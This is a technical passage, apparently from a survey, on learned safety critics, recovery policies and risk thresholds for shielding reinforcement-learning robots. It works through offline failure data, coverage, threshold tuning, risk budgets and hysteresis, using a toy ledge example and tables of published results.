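The most direct source is a scripted accident. For the navigation tasks and the physical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent at varied positions and drove it into the nearest obstacle. On the robot, they started half of the runs on each side of the workspace, so that the critic would not have to extrapolate from one side to the other. For Object Extraction, a simple controller guided the gripper toward the red block, and random noise in its commands made toppling likely once it got close. These are the resulting datasets:

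| Task | Transitions | Violating states | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 5.7% |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 9.7% |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 11.6% |
| Image Maze (camera input) | 20,000 | 3,466 | 17.3% |
| Object Extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 1.8% |
| Object Extraction with a moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 4.5% |
| Physical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 10.8% |

A competent system in normal operation would record far smaller shares of unsafe examples. Other projects also collected failures deliberately. Cao and Bansal scripted 3,000 runs of a simulated arm that has to carry a globe past a vase, and 1,286 of them failed. Human operators remotely controlled a real arm that tips a tomato into a bin, recording 350 successes and 150 failures. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, recorded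 720 runs of a robot playing Jenga, including 90 failures. Failures do little harm in all of these cases.

In a simulator, experimenters can collect unsafe examples without scripting them. For *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies on reward alone, which made them aggressive, and recorded 5,000 episodes of simulated highway traffic with frequent collisions. The remaining source is real incident logs. In *OSIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) point out that recordings of illegal driving, such as running red lights, often accumulate without anyone staging them, but their own experiments used simulated benchmark data.

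In Object Extraction, Thananjeyan and colleagues tested how much the offline data matter. Recovery RL did much worse without pretraining on these data. Performance dropped far less when they kept the pretraining but stopped updating the critic and recovery policy during the task, so the staged failures already contained most of what the critic needed. Performance was still good with 1,000 transitions instead of 20,000, and fell substantially only with fewer than 1,000. If the smaller set kept the same proportion of violations, it contained only about 18 violating states.

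Eighteen examples probably suffice here because the blocks topple in much the same way each time and the script is designed to topple them. In all of these tasks, the experimenter can restart the agent near any obstacle. Nobody can collect unsafe examples by restarting a power grid on the edge of a blackout, or a loaded lorry at full speed behind a braking car.

Even with restarts, the data can have gaps. On the physical robot, the recovery policy was not in control during any of the violations, and Thananjeyan and colleagues conclude that the critic's quality was the bottleneck there, despite its 649 examples. In simulated Object Extraction, by contrast, the recovery policy was already in control in more than 95% of violations, so the critic had flagged the danger and the recovery had failed.

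### Coverage

Coverage is how far the data include the states and actions that the running system will meet. Its standard measure is concentrability. Let d(s,a) be the share of a policy's moves in which it takes action a in state s, and let μ(s,a) be the share of such moves in the data. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) defines the concentrability of the policy as the smallest number C for which

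d(s,a) / μ(s,a) ≤ C for every state s and action a

If C is 50, the policy makes some move 50 times as often as that move appears in the data. If the policy makes a move that never appears in the data, C is infinite.

Suppose a mostly careful robot on the ledge has logged 100 moves. The table compares this log with the always-away and back-and-forth policies from earlier.

| Move | Share of the log | Always away | Back and forth |
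| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Away" at 2 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0 |
| "Toward" at 2 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Away" at 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| "Toward" at 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Concentrability | | 1.02 | 50 |

The log covers the careful policy almost perfectly. The back-and-forth policy relies on a move that appears only once in the log. The concentrability is infinite for a policy that also moves toward the ledge at position 1.

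Some theorems require the coverage coefficient to have a finite bound that holds for every possible policy. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from recorded data, calls this condition fairly strong and difficult to satisfy. *Exploiting Action Impact Regularity and Exogenous State Variables for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the coefficient becomes infinite when whoever collected the data did not randomise their actions enough, which is common in practice. Many theorists therefore assume only that the data cover one optimal policy. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) makes this assumption for learning under safety constraints.

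A dataset that covers one good policy can be enough for an agent that restricts itself to actions well represented in that dataset. A shield needs broader data because it has to evaluate every action the task policy proposes, including poor ones early in training. Data that cover only the best safe policy contain mostly actions the shield should approve and few it should reject.

Even with good coverage, a sample can be misleading by chance. The log contains ten "away" moves from position 1, each with a 10% chance of a fall, so the probability that none ended in a fall is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. In that case, the critic would rate both positions as perfectly safe, and its shield would not block the back-and-forth robot. Concentrability would not reveal the problem, because it compares only how often moves occur, not how they turn out.

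The rarer a failure is, the more attempts it usually takes to record one. If a move fails on average once in 1,000 attempts, 1,000 recorded attempts will contain no failure with probability 0.37. Careful operation also keeps the system away from the states where failures start. A robot that always moves away from the ledge needs about 91 episodes to make ten moves from position 1, while an experimenter who can start the robot there needs at most ten episodes.

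### What pessimism leaves out

The obvious response to sparse data is to assume that whatever is missing is unsafe. The conservative critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues does this for actions, by raising the estimated risk of an action that the policy chooses more often than it appears in the log. This helps when the log contains a state but not the action. In the ledge example, the log includes position 1 but no move toward the ledge from there, so the estimated risk of that move will rise if the policy starts proposing it.

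States missing from the log are a different problem, because the conservative loss averages only over recorded states. If position 1 is not in the log, the loss has no term for it, however strong the pessimism, and the critic's output there is whatever the network extrapolates from position 2.

The log can also omit an entire kind of failure. Suppose the dock has a loose board that will eventually give way. The log contains many arrivals at the dock, all labeled 0, and the new policy goes there about as often as the old one did. The conservative loss doesn't raise the critic's risk estimate there, since neither the state nor the action is unusual.

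In experiments, pessimism has not made up for dangers that nobody had identified. Seo and colleagues simulated an arm that must pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block ends up on the bottom one. Without a filter, 41% of attempts failed. A filter that learned from recorded failures, without added pessimism, reduced this to 30%. Two established conservative methods, adapted to the same task, failed in 33% and 41% of attempts. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested another method with conservative cost estimates, using logs that contained no violations. The method was safe in only 3 of 17 tasks and had the highest average cost of the methods compared.

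### Lopsided feedback once the shield runs

Recovery RL keeps updating its critic during the task, which should repair such gaps over time when the critic underrates a danger, but not when it overrates one. If the critic underrates a danger, the shield lets the action through, a violation eventually follows, and the critic receives a label of 1. When the critic overrates the danger of a harmless action, the shield rejects it and the robot carries out a recovery action instead. The critic's log stores only the recovery action, so the critic cannot correct its estimate for the rejected one.

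When a critic underestimates a danger, the error can take many attempts to correct. An action with a 1% chance of causing a violation takes 100 attempts on average to produce one, and each attempt without a violation lowers the critic's risk estimate further.

The critic can sometimes correct a false alarm without the agent trying the rejected action. If the offline data contain that action, the recursion recalculates its value whenever the estimate for the next state changes. For example, if a ledge robot slips to position 1 and gets back safely, the risk estimate for position 1 falls, which lowers the target for every logged "toward" move from position 2. A network also generalises from similar actions. Neither effect helps when the action is missing from the log and unlike anything in it. SQRL's practice phase tests the boundary by favouring permitted actions just below the threshold,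 but an action that the critic has wrongly placed far above the threshold still goes untried.

The amount and quality of the offline data therefore matter more than one might expect, given that the critic can be updated later. Several groups have looked for substitutes to use when real violations are scarce.

### Imagined violations from a written rule

Operators often stop a robot just before it hits something, so the log ends in a state where a collision was about to happen but contains no violation. An ordinary critic then has no data from which to learn that such states are dangerous. Xue and colleagues' method, PROCO, replaces the missing violations with a written description of the constraint and a model, learned from safe data, of how the system moves.

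A language model first receives an explanation of the state variables and the constraint, then writes a short program that labels states as safe or unsafe. The instructions specify a stricter rule than the real constraint, so the program also flags states close to a violation. Xue and colleagues check the program against up to 100 real unsafe transitions, all of which it should flag. They also check that the share of the safe log it flags falls within a preset range. If the program fails either check, the language model receives the results and tries again.

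Several dynamics models, trained on the safe log, then predict what would happen next. The current policy acts inside these models for a few steps, starting from recorded states and with random noise added to its actions. PROCO keeps only the imagined runs that reach a state flagged by the program. The reachability critic learns from these runs and from the relabelled log. For each imagined transition, it uses the most dangerous of the models' predictions.

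The stricter rule matters because prediction errors accumulate. In Xue and colleagues' analysis, these errors can hide the danger of a doomed state by up to

γᵗ · t · K · δ

where γ is the discount, t is the number of steps until the violation, δ is the error of the models, and K measures how strongly the expected violation can change when the predicted states shift. A stricter rule brings the flagged states closer, which makes t smaller and leaves less time for errors to grow.

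Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing methods for learning safe policies from recorded data:

| Method | Safe tasks, without → with PROCO | Average cost | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSPC | 2 → 8 of 17 | 6.99 → 1.44 | 0.38 → 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 → 12 of 17 | 4.96 → 0.69 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
| FISOR | 0 → 15 of 17 | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.14 |

The large gain in safety comes with a large loss of reward. The tests also count a normalised cost of up to 1 as safe, so a "safe" agent may still commit some violations. More encouragingly, PROCO almost never rated a state as safe when a version of FISOR trained on many real unsafe samples rated it as unsafe. When Xue and colleagues added real unsafe data back, PROCO kept its safety advantage while such data were scarce. With the full set, adding PROCO involved a trade-off between safety and reward.

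These logs were easier to learn from than a real accident-free log would be. Xue and colleagues made them by deleting the unsafe data from benchmark recordings of policies that violated constraints, so the logs probably still show the agent approaching danger many times. The results also depend on the quality of both the dynamics model and the language model. In the navigation tasks, where the dynamics are hard to learn, longer imagined runs made the agent less safe. DeepSeek R1 gave less safe results than o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The program can flag only failures that someone thought to describe, so it would not find the loose board at the dock.

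A dynamics model could help in the ledge example. The log may contain no fall from position 1, but it has 89 "away" moves from position 2, and about nine of them slipped. A model that treats the action as working the same way everywhere could apply the slip to position 1 and predict the fall. PROCO's models, as Xue and colleagues define them, minimise squared error, which favours the average movement. Here the average is 0.8 of a step away from the ledge, so a model that predicts only the average would never predict a slip. A model that predicts the full range of outcomes would be better suited to problems where the danger comes from chance.

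### One label for a whole run

Sometimes the log contains violations but few labels. A supervisor who stops a robot marks one moment in the run, without indicating which earlier actions led to it. Gelo and colleagues spread this label over the run by training a sequence model on many runs to predict, after each step, whether the run will end in a stop. The cost of a step is the change in this prediction, and a correction at the last step makes the costs add up to the original label.

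Suppose a run ends in a stop, and the predictions after its four steps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The costs are then 0.1, 0, 0.5 and 0.4, including a correction of 0.1 in the last one. The third step gets the largest cost because the prediction jumped there. Because the total for every run stays the same, the best policy under the constraint also stays the same, even if the sequence model is poor. A better model makes the costs easier to learn from.

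In simulated highway driving and a simulated reaching task, this cut violations roughly fivefold without a significant loss of reward. The reported violation rates are somewhat optimistic because they come from the safest of three trained policies. The method also tolerated bad labels better than competing methods when Gelo and colleagues moved the stops by up to 15 steps and when they reversed the labels of 20% of the runs.

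A learned shield could not use these costs directly. In the example, the cost remaining before the fourth step is 0.4, even though the run is about to end in a violation. A critic trained on such costs no longer estimates the probability of a later violation, so there is no clear way to compare its output with a risk threshold. The sequence model's own prediction is closer to what a shield needs. Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires good coverage and that it finds situations that tend to precede violations rather than the actions that cause them.

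Burnwal and colleagues use even less detailed data, with a small set of bad runs, a large mixed set and no labels for individual steps. Their cost model learns to give a bad run a higher total cost than a run from the mixed set, on the assumption that the mixed runs are safer on average. When they cut the set of bad runs from 50 to 20, 10 and then 5 on one navigation task, safety declined gradually, which they attribute to the smaller set covering fewer kinds of bad behaviour. A person can judge whole runs instead of labelling each step, but the method still needs bad runs to learn from.

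### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, handles the lack of failure examples by treating any situation its world model cannot predict reliably as a failure. In one example, they trained a world model on images that never showed a car entering a certain forbidden area. When the model simulated the car driving in, the car jumped to a safe position elsewhere. Without this rule, a critic trained on such simulated runs would learn that the area is harmless.

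To measure unfamiliarity, they train several networks to predict the next state, each with a probability distribution, and compute

u = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide spread, the two terms are equal and u is zero, because the outcome is noisy but familiar. If they predict different outcomes, the combined distribution is wider than its parts and u is large. The filter flags a transition when u exceeds a limit. Seo and colleagues set this limit on held-out runs from the same source as the training data, so that few familiar runs exceed it. This calibration needs no examples of the unseen failures. The critic then learns to avoid flagged transitions as well as known failures.

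In one test, a filter trained on 1,000 safe car trajectories and no failures recognised 95% of unsafe states and approved 93% of safe ones. With a looser limit, it recognised only 43% of unsafe states. In the block task, UNISafe reduced failures to 20%, from 30% with the filter based only on recorded failures. However, it overrode the task policy on 38% of steps instead of 7%, and left 8% of attempts unfinished instead of 1%. A variant that also counted ordinary noise as unfamiliar reduced failures to 18% but left 28% of attempts unfinished.

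The assumption breaks down when all the networks make the same mistake. In Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, UNISafe's disagreement score was no higher than elsewhere, and it stayed below the limit until the car crashed. The networks had all learned from runs on normal ground, so they agreed on the wrong speed. Likewise, on the ledge, if the ten "away" moves from position 1 all ended well, several networks trained on them can agree that the move is safe. Seo and colleagues accept that the prediction for a familiar transition can still be wrong.

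Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the robot observes next. The filter draws a radius around the predicted state, based on recent prediction errors, and judges the action by the worst state within it. The radius is the 1 − αₜ quantile of past errors, up to a fixed maximum, and αₜ changes after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ · (α − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With Cao and Bansal's settings, α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.04 and widens the radius, while a hit raises αₜ by 0.01 and lets the radius shrink. Without the fixed maximum, about 20% of errors would fall outside the radius in the long run. This rate applies to prediction errors, and Cao and Bansal do not claim a guarantee against violations.

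They tested the filter on recorded tomato throws that had failed. When the robot received its camera images late, the best competing filter rescued half as many throws as theirs did. In the simulated vase task with similar disturbances, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate but often stalled because it kept classifying the arm's situation as unfamiliar. Their filter failed somewhat more often but completed more attempts. However, it can respond only after a prediction has gone wrong. On a slippery floor, the car has a few steps to react, but at position 1 on the ledge, the first wrong prediction may come only when the agent falls.

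### When danger and safety look alike

More examples do not help if the critic's input hides the difference between a safe action and a dangerous one. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure this problem for filters that work from compressed camera images. They sort recorded transitions into cells of similar states and actions. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. To block every recorded unsafe transition, a filter that makes one decision per cell must also block all of these safe ones.

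Suppose one of the ten "away" moves from position 1 in the ledge log ended in a fall, and the other 99 moves in the log were safe. If the critic's input includes the position, the fall shares a cell with nine safe moves, and the overlap is 9%. If a blurry camera makes positions 1 and 2 look the same, the fall shares a cell with 98 safe moves, and the overlap is 99%, so a filter that blocks the fall must also block nearly every safe move.

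Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of giving the filter its input in a visual navigation task. A separate image encoder, trained only on safety labels, had the lowest overlap, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. An encoder trained only to predict what comes next may discard details that matter for safety, and a better classifier cannot recover them.

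Mootz and colleagues also need unsafe examples after training, to set the threshold for their filters. Keeping the probability of accepting an unsafe action below a chosen level δ takes at least 1/δ − 1 unsafe actions that neither the encoder nor the classifier has seen, which is 19 for a level of 5% and 99 for 1%. These examples must also resemble the dangers the robot will meet in use, and scripted collisions may not.

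## Setting the threshold for taking control

The critic outputs a number, and the designer has to decide how high it may go before the task policy loses control. In symbols, when the task policy proposes an action a in state s, Recovery RL executes

a if Q(s,a) ≤ ε, and otherwise an action from the recovery policy

where ε is the risk threshold. The critic scores the action as well as the state, so the shield can act before the robot does anything wrong. Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that a critic of states alone would have to wait until the robot had reached an unsafe state.

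### How early the shield reacts

A threshold of 0.15 looks like a limit of 15% on the chance of an accident, but with a risk discount it also sets a distance in time. A violation that is certain to come in k steps has the value γᵏ, so a perfect critic rejects the action only if γᵏ is above ε, which means

k < ln ε / ln γ

For Recovery RL's Maze task, the discount is 0.5 and the threshold 0.15. A certain collision scores 0.5 one step ahead, 0.25 two steps ahead and 0.125 three steps ahead, so the shield reacts only within the last two steps. The same calculation for all the tasks, using the settings for the version with a directly trained recovery policy, gives these distances:

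| Task | Risk discount | Threshold | Steps of warning before a certain violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 5 |
| Navigation 2 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Maze | 0.50 | 0.15 | 2 |
| Image Maze | 0.65 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Object Extraction | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Object Extraction with a moving obstacle | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 |
| Physical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 |

The threshold alone is a poor measure of how cautious a shield is. The physical robot's threshold is a sixth of Navigation 1's, yet both shields react five steps ahead.

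If the violation is only probable, the warning comes later or not at all. A violation with probability p in k steps contributes p·γᵏ, so with the Maze settings, even a violation on the next step triggers the shield only if its probability is above 30%. The 10% chance of a fall at position 1 on the ledge therefore never triggers it.

The warning must come early enough for the recovery policy to work. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that it must allow for delays in sensing and in switching to that policy. A robot that needs four steps to stop will hit the obstacle if its shield reacts only two steps ahead, however accurate the critic is. Two steps last 0.2 seconds at ten decisions per second but only 0.04 seconds at fifty, so an engineer who speeds up the control loop must also adjust the discount or the threshold.

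### Why the discount is not close to 1

A discount of 0.99 avoids short warnings, but with a threshold of 0.15 the shield would react to an inevitable violation 188 steps ahead, which is far too early in most tasks. To get five steps of warning with this discount, the designer would have to set the threshold between 0.941 and 0.951. With a discount of 0.8, any threshold from 0.262 to just under 0.328 gives the same warning, a range about seven times as wide. A network error of 0.02 could move the alarm by two steps with a discount of 0.99 and by at most one with a discount of 0.8.

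A high discount also gives high values to states that are dangerous only because of what the policy will do much later. For the ledge robot that moves back and forth, these are the correct values at two discounts:

| Action | Discount 0.5 | Discount 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Toward" at 2 | 0.032 | 0.83 |
| "Away" at 1 | 0.065 | 0.84 |
| "Toward" at 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 |

With a discount factor of 0.5, the one action that leads straight off the ledge stands out. At 0.99, every action scores high because this robot will eventually fall whatever it does now. Those scores are accurate, but they make it hard to find a threshold that stops the worst action and lets the others through. This probably partly explains why high values spread across the whole map in Thananjeyan and colleagues' navigation tasks.

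The Recovery RL paper also tested how much the exact threshold matters, by training on Object Extraction ten times at each of several settings. With the discount fixed, Recovery RL had relatively few violations and still succeeded at the task over a range of thresholds. Three methods that trained a single policy with a penalty for risk were more sensitive to the size of the penalty. One possible reason Recovery RL tolerates different thresholds is that, by the formula, raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.35 at a discount of 0.85 shortens the warning before a violation only from eight steps to six.

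However, this was a single simulated task, and the experimenters had already tuned both numbers for the best ratio of successes to violations. Such tuning requires many training runs with accidents, which are acceptable in a simulator but rarely on real equipment.

### A limit on each step does not limit the total

A learned shield shares this weakness with the formal shield that allowed the back-and-forth robot. Suppose the robot runs with the Maze settings and its task policy always proposes "toward". At position 2, the proposal scores 0.032, so the shield allows it. At position 1, it scores 0.5, so the recovery policy takes over and moves the robot away.

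In 50 steps the robot visits position 1 up to 25 times, with a 10% chance of falling each time, so it falls with probability 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93. Without a time limit, it is certain to fall. The critic makes no errors in this example, and the shield overrides the task policy every time the policy is about to step off the ledge.

The earlier examples with a threshold of 0.12 showed that changing whose future the critic predicts does not reliably fix this. A better fix is a single risk budget for the whole episode, like the one in Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' formal shield. The simplest version divides the budget equally among the steps, which *RECREG* describes as typically too conservative. With a budget of 0.12 over 50 steps, each step is allowed a risk of 0.0024. Even "away" at position 2 has a risk of 0.011, so the task policy could never act, even when it proposed the best available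 action. If the episode has no fixed length, the limits can shrink over time so that their sum stays within the budget. *RECREG* gives one such series, which allots 61% of the budget to the first step and 0.6% to the tenth, leaving the task policy very little freedom after the start.

*RECREG* also describes a less wasteful method that keeps a running balance. The shield allows an action if its total risk, assuming that the recovery policy takes over afterwards, is below the balance. It then charges only r, the chance that this step itself causes a violation. If the agent survives, the new balance is

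(old balance − r) / (1 − r)

In the ledge example, the robot starts at position 2 with a balance of 0.12. The shield allows "toward" because its total risk is 0.110. This step cannot cause a fall, so the balance stays at 0.12. At position 1, the recovery policy moves away, with a 10% chance of a fall. If the robot survives, its balance becomes (0.12 − 0.10)/0.9, or about 0.022. Back at position 2, the shield now rejects "toward" but would still let the task policy move away. The robot therefore gets one trip toward the ledge, as it did with the formal shield's budget.

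Subtracting the whole 0.110 at the first step would count the same danger twice, once when the robot approaches the ledge and again when it is there. The balance would drop to 0.010, and the shield would then reject even "away" at position 2.

A budget requires real probabilities, which a critic with a discount of 0.5 does not estimate. The learned version of *RECREG* therefore estimates the chance of a violation within a fixed number of steps. *ProSh* also attaches a remaining budget to each state, but measures it in expected discounted cost. *RECREG* proves that the total risk stays within the budget if the shield estimates each step's risk correctly, and notes that a designer who simply tunes the limit for each step loses this guarantee.

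### What to do with a rejected action

A shield that rejects an action must replace it with another. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) observes that researchers have paid relatively little attention to this part of the design.

Resampling from the task policy, as SQRL does, keeps the agent close to what it has learned about the task but works only if the task policy sometimes proposes a safe action. If only 1% of its proposals are safe, 100 attempts will all fail with probability 0.37. The ledge policy that always proposes "toward" would never produce a safe alternative at position 1.

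A second option is to change the proposal as little as possible. For a block-stacking task, *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter that draws 100 actions from a safe policy and makes 100 slightly altered copies of the proposal. Among those that pass the threshold, it picks the one closest to the proposal. If none passes, it uses the safe policy's average action. This is meant to avoid the jitter caused by switching between two policies with different aims. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) addresses the same problem with a filter that changes the proposed action only as much as safety requires and has a setting for how strongly it intervenes near the boundary.

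A small correction replaces the proposed action with the closest one that passes. That action will often score just inside the threshold, where a small error in the critic can let an unsafe action through. Small corrections also fail when only a hard stop will prevent an accident.

Full recovery can use the whole range of actions, but a recovery policy that only minimises risk ignores the task. In tests by Thananjeyan and colleagues on six simulated tasks, Recovery RL had a better ratio of successes to violations than a version of SQRL. However, that version also penalised risk when training the task policy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of resampling.

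### Separate thresholds for entering and leaving

With a single threshold, the recovery policy returns control to the task policy as soon as a proposed action passes, often when the robot is only just out of danger. The task policy may then steer it straight back. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a robot arm to insert a USB plug using a single-threshold shield. They report that control can switch repeatedly near the boundary early in training, and that this happened less often as the task policy improved.

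The usual remedy is hysteresis, where recovery starts at one risk level and ends only at a lower one. Suppose that, on the ledge with the Maze discount, recovery starts when a proposal scores above 0.15 and ends when one scores 0.02 or less. The robot takes its first step toward the ledge as before, and recovery starts at position 1. If the robot gets back to position 2, "toward" still scores about 0.03, so the recovery policy keeps control and continues to the dock. The chance of a fall drops from 1 to 0.110, the same as with the budget. But this depends on a well-placed lower threshold. If it were 0.05, the task policy would regain control at position 2 and the loop would start again.

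*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* tested hysteresis with a pole balanced on a cart and with a simulated drone. It measures risk as the number of steps that its safety policy, which serves as the recovery policy, would need to return the system to a safe region. The estimate is the average of the worst 10% of predicted outcomes, and it jumps to its maximum if the system is likely to come too close to a failure. The safety policy takes control when this number would exceed the upper threshold even if the safety policy chose the next action. It returns control when the number for the task policy's proposed action falls below the lower threshold.

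On the cart, the three settings gave very different results:

| Enter above | Leave below | Safety during training | Goals reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 steps | 70 steps | very many mistakes | more than with 70 and 30 |
| 30 steps | 30 steps | no mistakes in any run | very few |
| 70 steps | 30 steps | at most 27 mistakes in a run | about 70% |

An agent without a shield reached about 98% of its goals, so even the best compromise meant reaching considerably fewer goals. Part of the loss occurred because the safety policy tended to keep the cart away from goals near the ends of the track.

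With thresholds of 70 and 30, every mistake on the cart came after one of the late handovers described earlier. The experimenters found that the safety policy had too little training in some of these situations, so a better-trained one might have coped with the late handover. Handing over earlier, with both thresholds at 30, prevented every mistake, which supports their conclusion about timing.

Hysteresis made the drone less safe. Equal thresholds were the safest, and the gap between 20 and 10 steps seemed to make the system less stable. A longer recovery phase helps only if the recovery policy brings the system to a calmer state, and designers have to test this for each system.

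### A graded response

A shield can also combine small corrections with full recovery. Chen and Nan (2026), in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, argue that a single threshold for full recovery tends to be either so high that the shield acts only when a slight change of course is no longer enough, or so low that the recovery policy constantly interrupts the task.

Their shield protects a task policy that has finished training. Its critic has two outputs, one for the risk of a collision and one for the accumulated cost of getting close to obstacles. In the maze tasks, the shield goes through these checks at each step:

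1. If the robot is not moving toward the nearest obstacle, the shield leaves the action alone.
2. If the collision risk is at least 0.50 and the obstacle is closer than 0.25 units, the recovery policy takes over. Its settings include a larger exit distance of 0.35 and a limit of 20 steps on how long it can hold control.
3. If the collision risk is at least 0.40, the shield looks for a small correction. It also does so at a risk of 0.30 if the cost of close approaches is high, or at any risk if its two critics disagree by 0.30 or more.
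4. Otherwise, the shield leaves the action alone.

To find a correction, the shield samples 64 actions near the proposed action, discards those that do not lower the estimated collision risk, and improves the best four in eight small steps. It accepts the result if the estimated risk falls by at least 0.0005, which is a very low threshold. If no candidate meets it, the robot carries out the original action despite the warning.

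Chen and Nan measured what each layer contributes in two simulated mazes and in a simulated task where an arm has to lift an object over a wall:

| Response | Episodes with a collision, medium maze | Episodes with a collision, large maze | Collision-free episodes, arm (of 150) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62% | 63% | 9 |
| Small corrections only | 46% | 46% | not tested |
| Recovery only | 42% | 51% | 108 |
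| Both | 31% | 40% | 130 |

Both layers helped. Recovery alone did better than small corrections alone in the medium maze, but worse in the narrower, more complicated corridors of the large one. On the arm, adding small corrections reduced recovery interventions from 12.6 to 10.8 per episode, which suggests that early corrections kept some situations from becoming emergencies. The full shield did not noticeably reduce task success in the mazes, and on the arm success rose from 90% to 95%, because the unprotected policy sometimes got stuck against the wall.

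Chen and Nan also ran Recovery RL on the arm task. With a threshold of 0.5, it had collisions in 6% of episodes but never completed the task. With a threshold of 0.8, it completed the task 92% of the time but had collisions in 97% of episodes. The choice of threshold mattered much more here than on Object Extraction. These results probably overstate Recovery RL's sensitivity to the threshold, because Chen and Nan trained the system at 0.5 and changed the threshold only afterwards, so the critic's predictions were for a composite policy that was no longer in use. Their own method also uses a different kind of recovery policy, which adjusts the task policy's action, while the one in their version of Recovery RL replaces it. The arm results come from a single training run of each method, and in all the tasks the simulator supplied exact distances to obstacles.

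### Choosing the numbers

Tuning can start with the recovery policy. Suppose that in staged tests it needs four steps to stop the robot, and that the camera adds a delay of one step. The shield then has to react five steps before a violation, which with a discount of 0.8 requires a threshold between 0.262 and 0.328. A lower threshold lets the shield react in time to violations that are likely but not certain. It can also compensate for errors in the critic, an adjustment that *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) recommends for its own filter.

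The next step is to test candidate thresholds on recorded runs that the critic has not trained on. Shithil and Liu used 50 successful and 50 failed runs for each task, and set two thresholds, one for the estimated risk and one for the critic's uncertainty about it. Exceeding either one triggers recovery. On the real USB task, adding the uncertainty threshold cut the average number of unsafe events during training from 32 to 15 and raised final success from 66% to 83%. Moving both thresholds up or down by 20% changed the success rate by less than 5% on this task and by less than 9% on two simulated ones. Those figures cover only success, and the number of unsafe events could change much more.

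Any threshold makes two kinds of error. In the USB task, Shithil and Liu's critic missed 18% of the runs that failed and raised an alarm in 14% of the safe ones. To weigh these errors, let p be the share of runs that would end in a violation without a shield, m the share of those that the critic misses, and f the share of safe runs with a false alarm. If a violation costs C times as much as a needless intervention, the average cost of a run is

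p·m·C + (1 − p)·f

A stricter setting than this one might miss only 10% of failures but raise false alarms in 30% of safe runs. In a test set where half the runs fail, the stricter setting is better if a violation is more than twice as bad as a needless intervention. If only one run in 100 would fail in real use, a violation has to be about 200 times as bad. Test sets need many failures to measure m, so the designer has to put the failure rate expected in real use into the formula afterwards. Even 50 failed runs give only a rough estimate of m, since five misses among them are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 22%.

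The error rates also change with the surroundings. When Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and rearranged the cables, the share of failures their critic missed rose from 18% to 43%, although false alarms became rarer. A designer who expects such changes should include them in the test runs.

An alarm that comes too late for recovery should count as a miss. Such misses are easy to overlook because the log contains both an alarm and an intervention. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that they attribute late alarms to the recovery policy in their breakdown of violations. *SafeExplorer* (2026) checks for late alarms more directly by saving every state where recovery began and replaying the recovery policy from there. On a simulated four-legged robot with an unreliable recovery policy, recovery survived from 91% of these states, compared with 70% for a variant of the method that did less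 to keep the robot where recovery works.

In a simulator, the designer can also start this replay a few steps before each alarm. If recovery succeeds from the earlier states but fails from the alarm states, the threshold for entering recovery is too high. If it fails from both, an earlier alarm will not help much, and the recovery policy needs more training.

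## Training the recovery policy and the task policy together

The recovery policy has to learn to move the agent out of danger, and the task policy has to learn its task while the recovery policy keeps overriding its actions. Recovery RL trains both policies at the same time but uses different records of the same events for each.

### The algorithm, step by step

Before the task begins, Thananjeyan and colleagues train the safety critic and the recovery policy on the offline data. The task policy usually starts untrained, although in Object Extraction its value function got a head start from 1,000 recorded transitions of successful lifts. Every time step then follows the same sequence:

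1. The task policy proposes an action, the critic scores it, and the robot carries out either that action or the recovery policy's.
2. The algorithm observes the next state, the task reward and whether a violation occurred.
3. It stores the step in two buffers, one for the task policy and one for the safety components. The second buffer already holds the offline data.
4. It updates the task policy from the first buffer, and the critic and recovery policy from the second.

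Suppose the ledge robot is at position 1 and the task policy proposes "toward". The recovery policy moves the robot away instead, and it reaches position 2. The buffers then hold these records:

| Buffer | From | Action stored | To | Also stored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task policy | 1 | "toward" (proposed) | 2 | task reward |
| Critic and recovery policy | 1 | "away" (carried out) | 2 | violation label |

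The task policy's record describes the ledge incorrectly, because a move toward the ledge from position 1 ends in a fall. Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately store the record this way.

### Why the task policy learns from the wrong action

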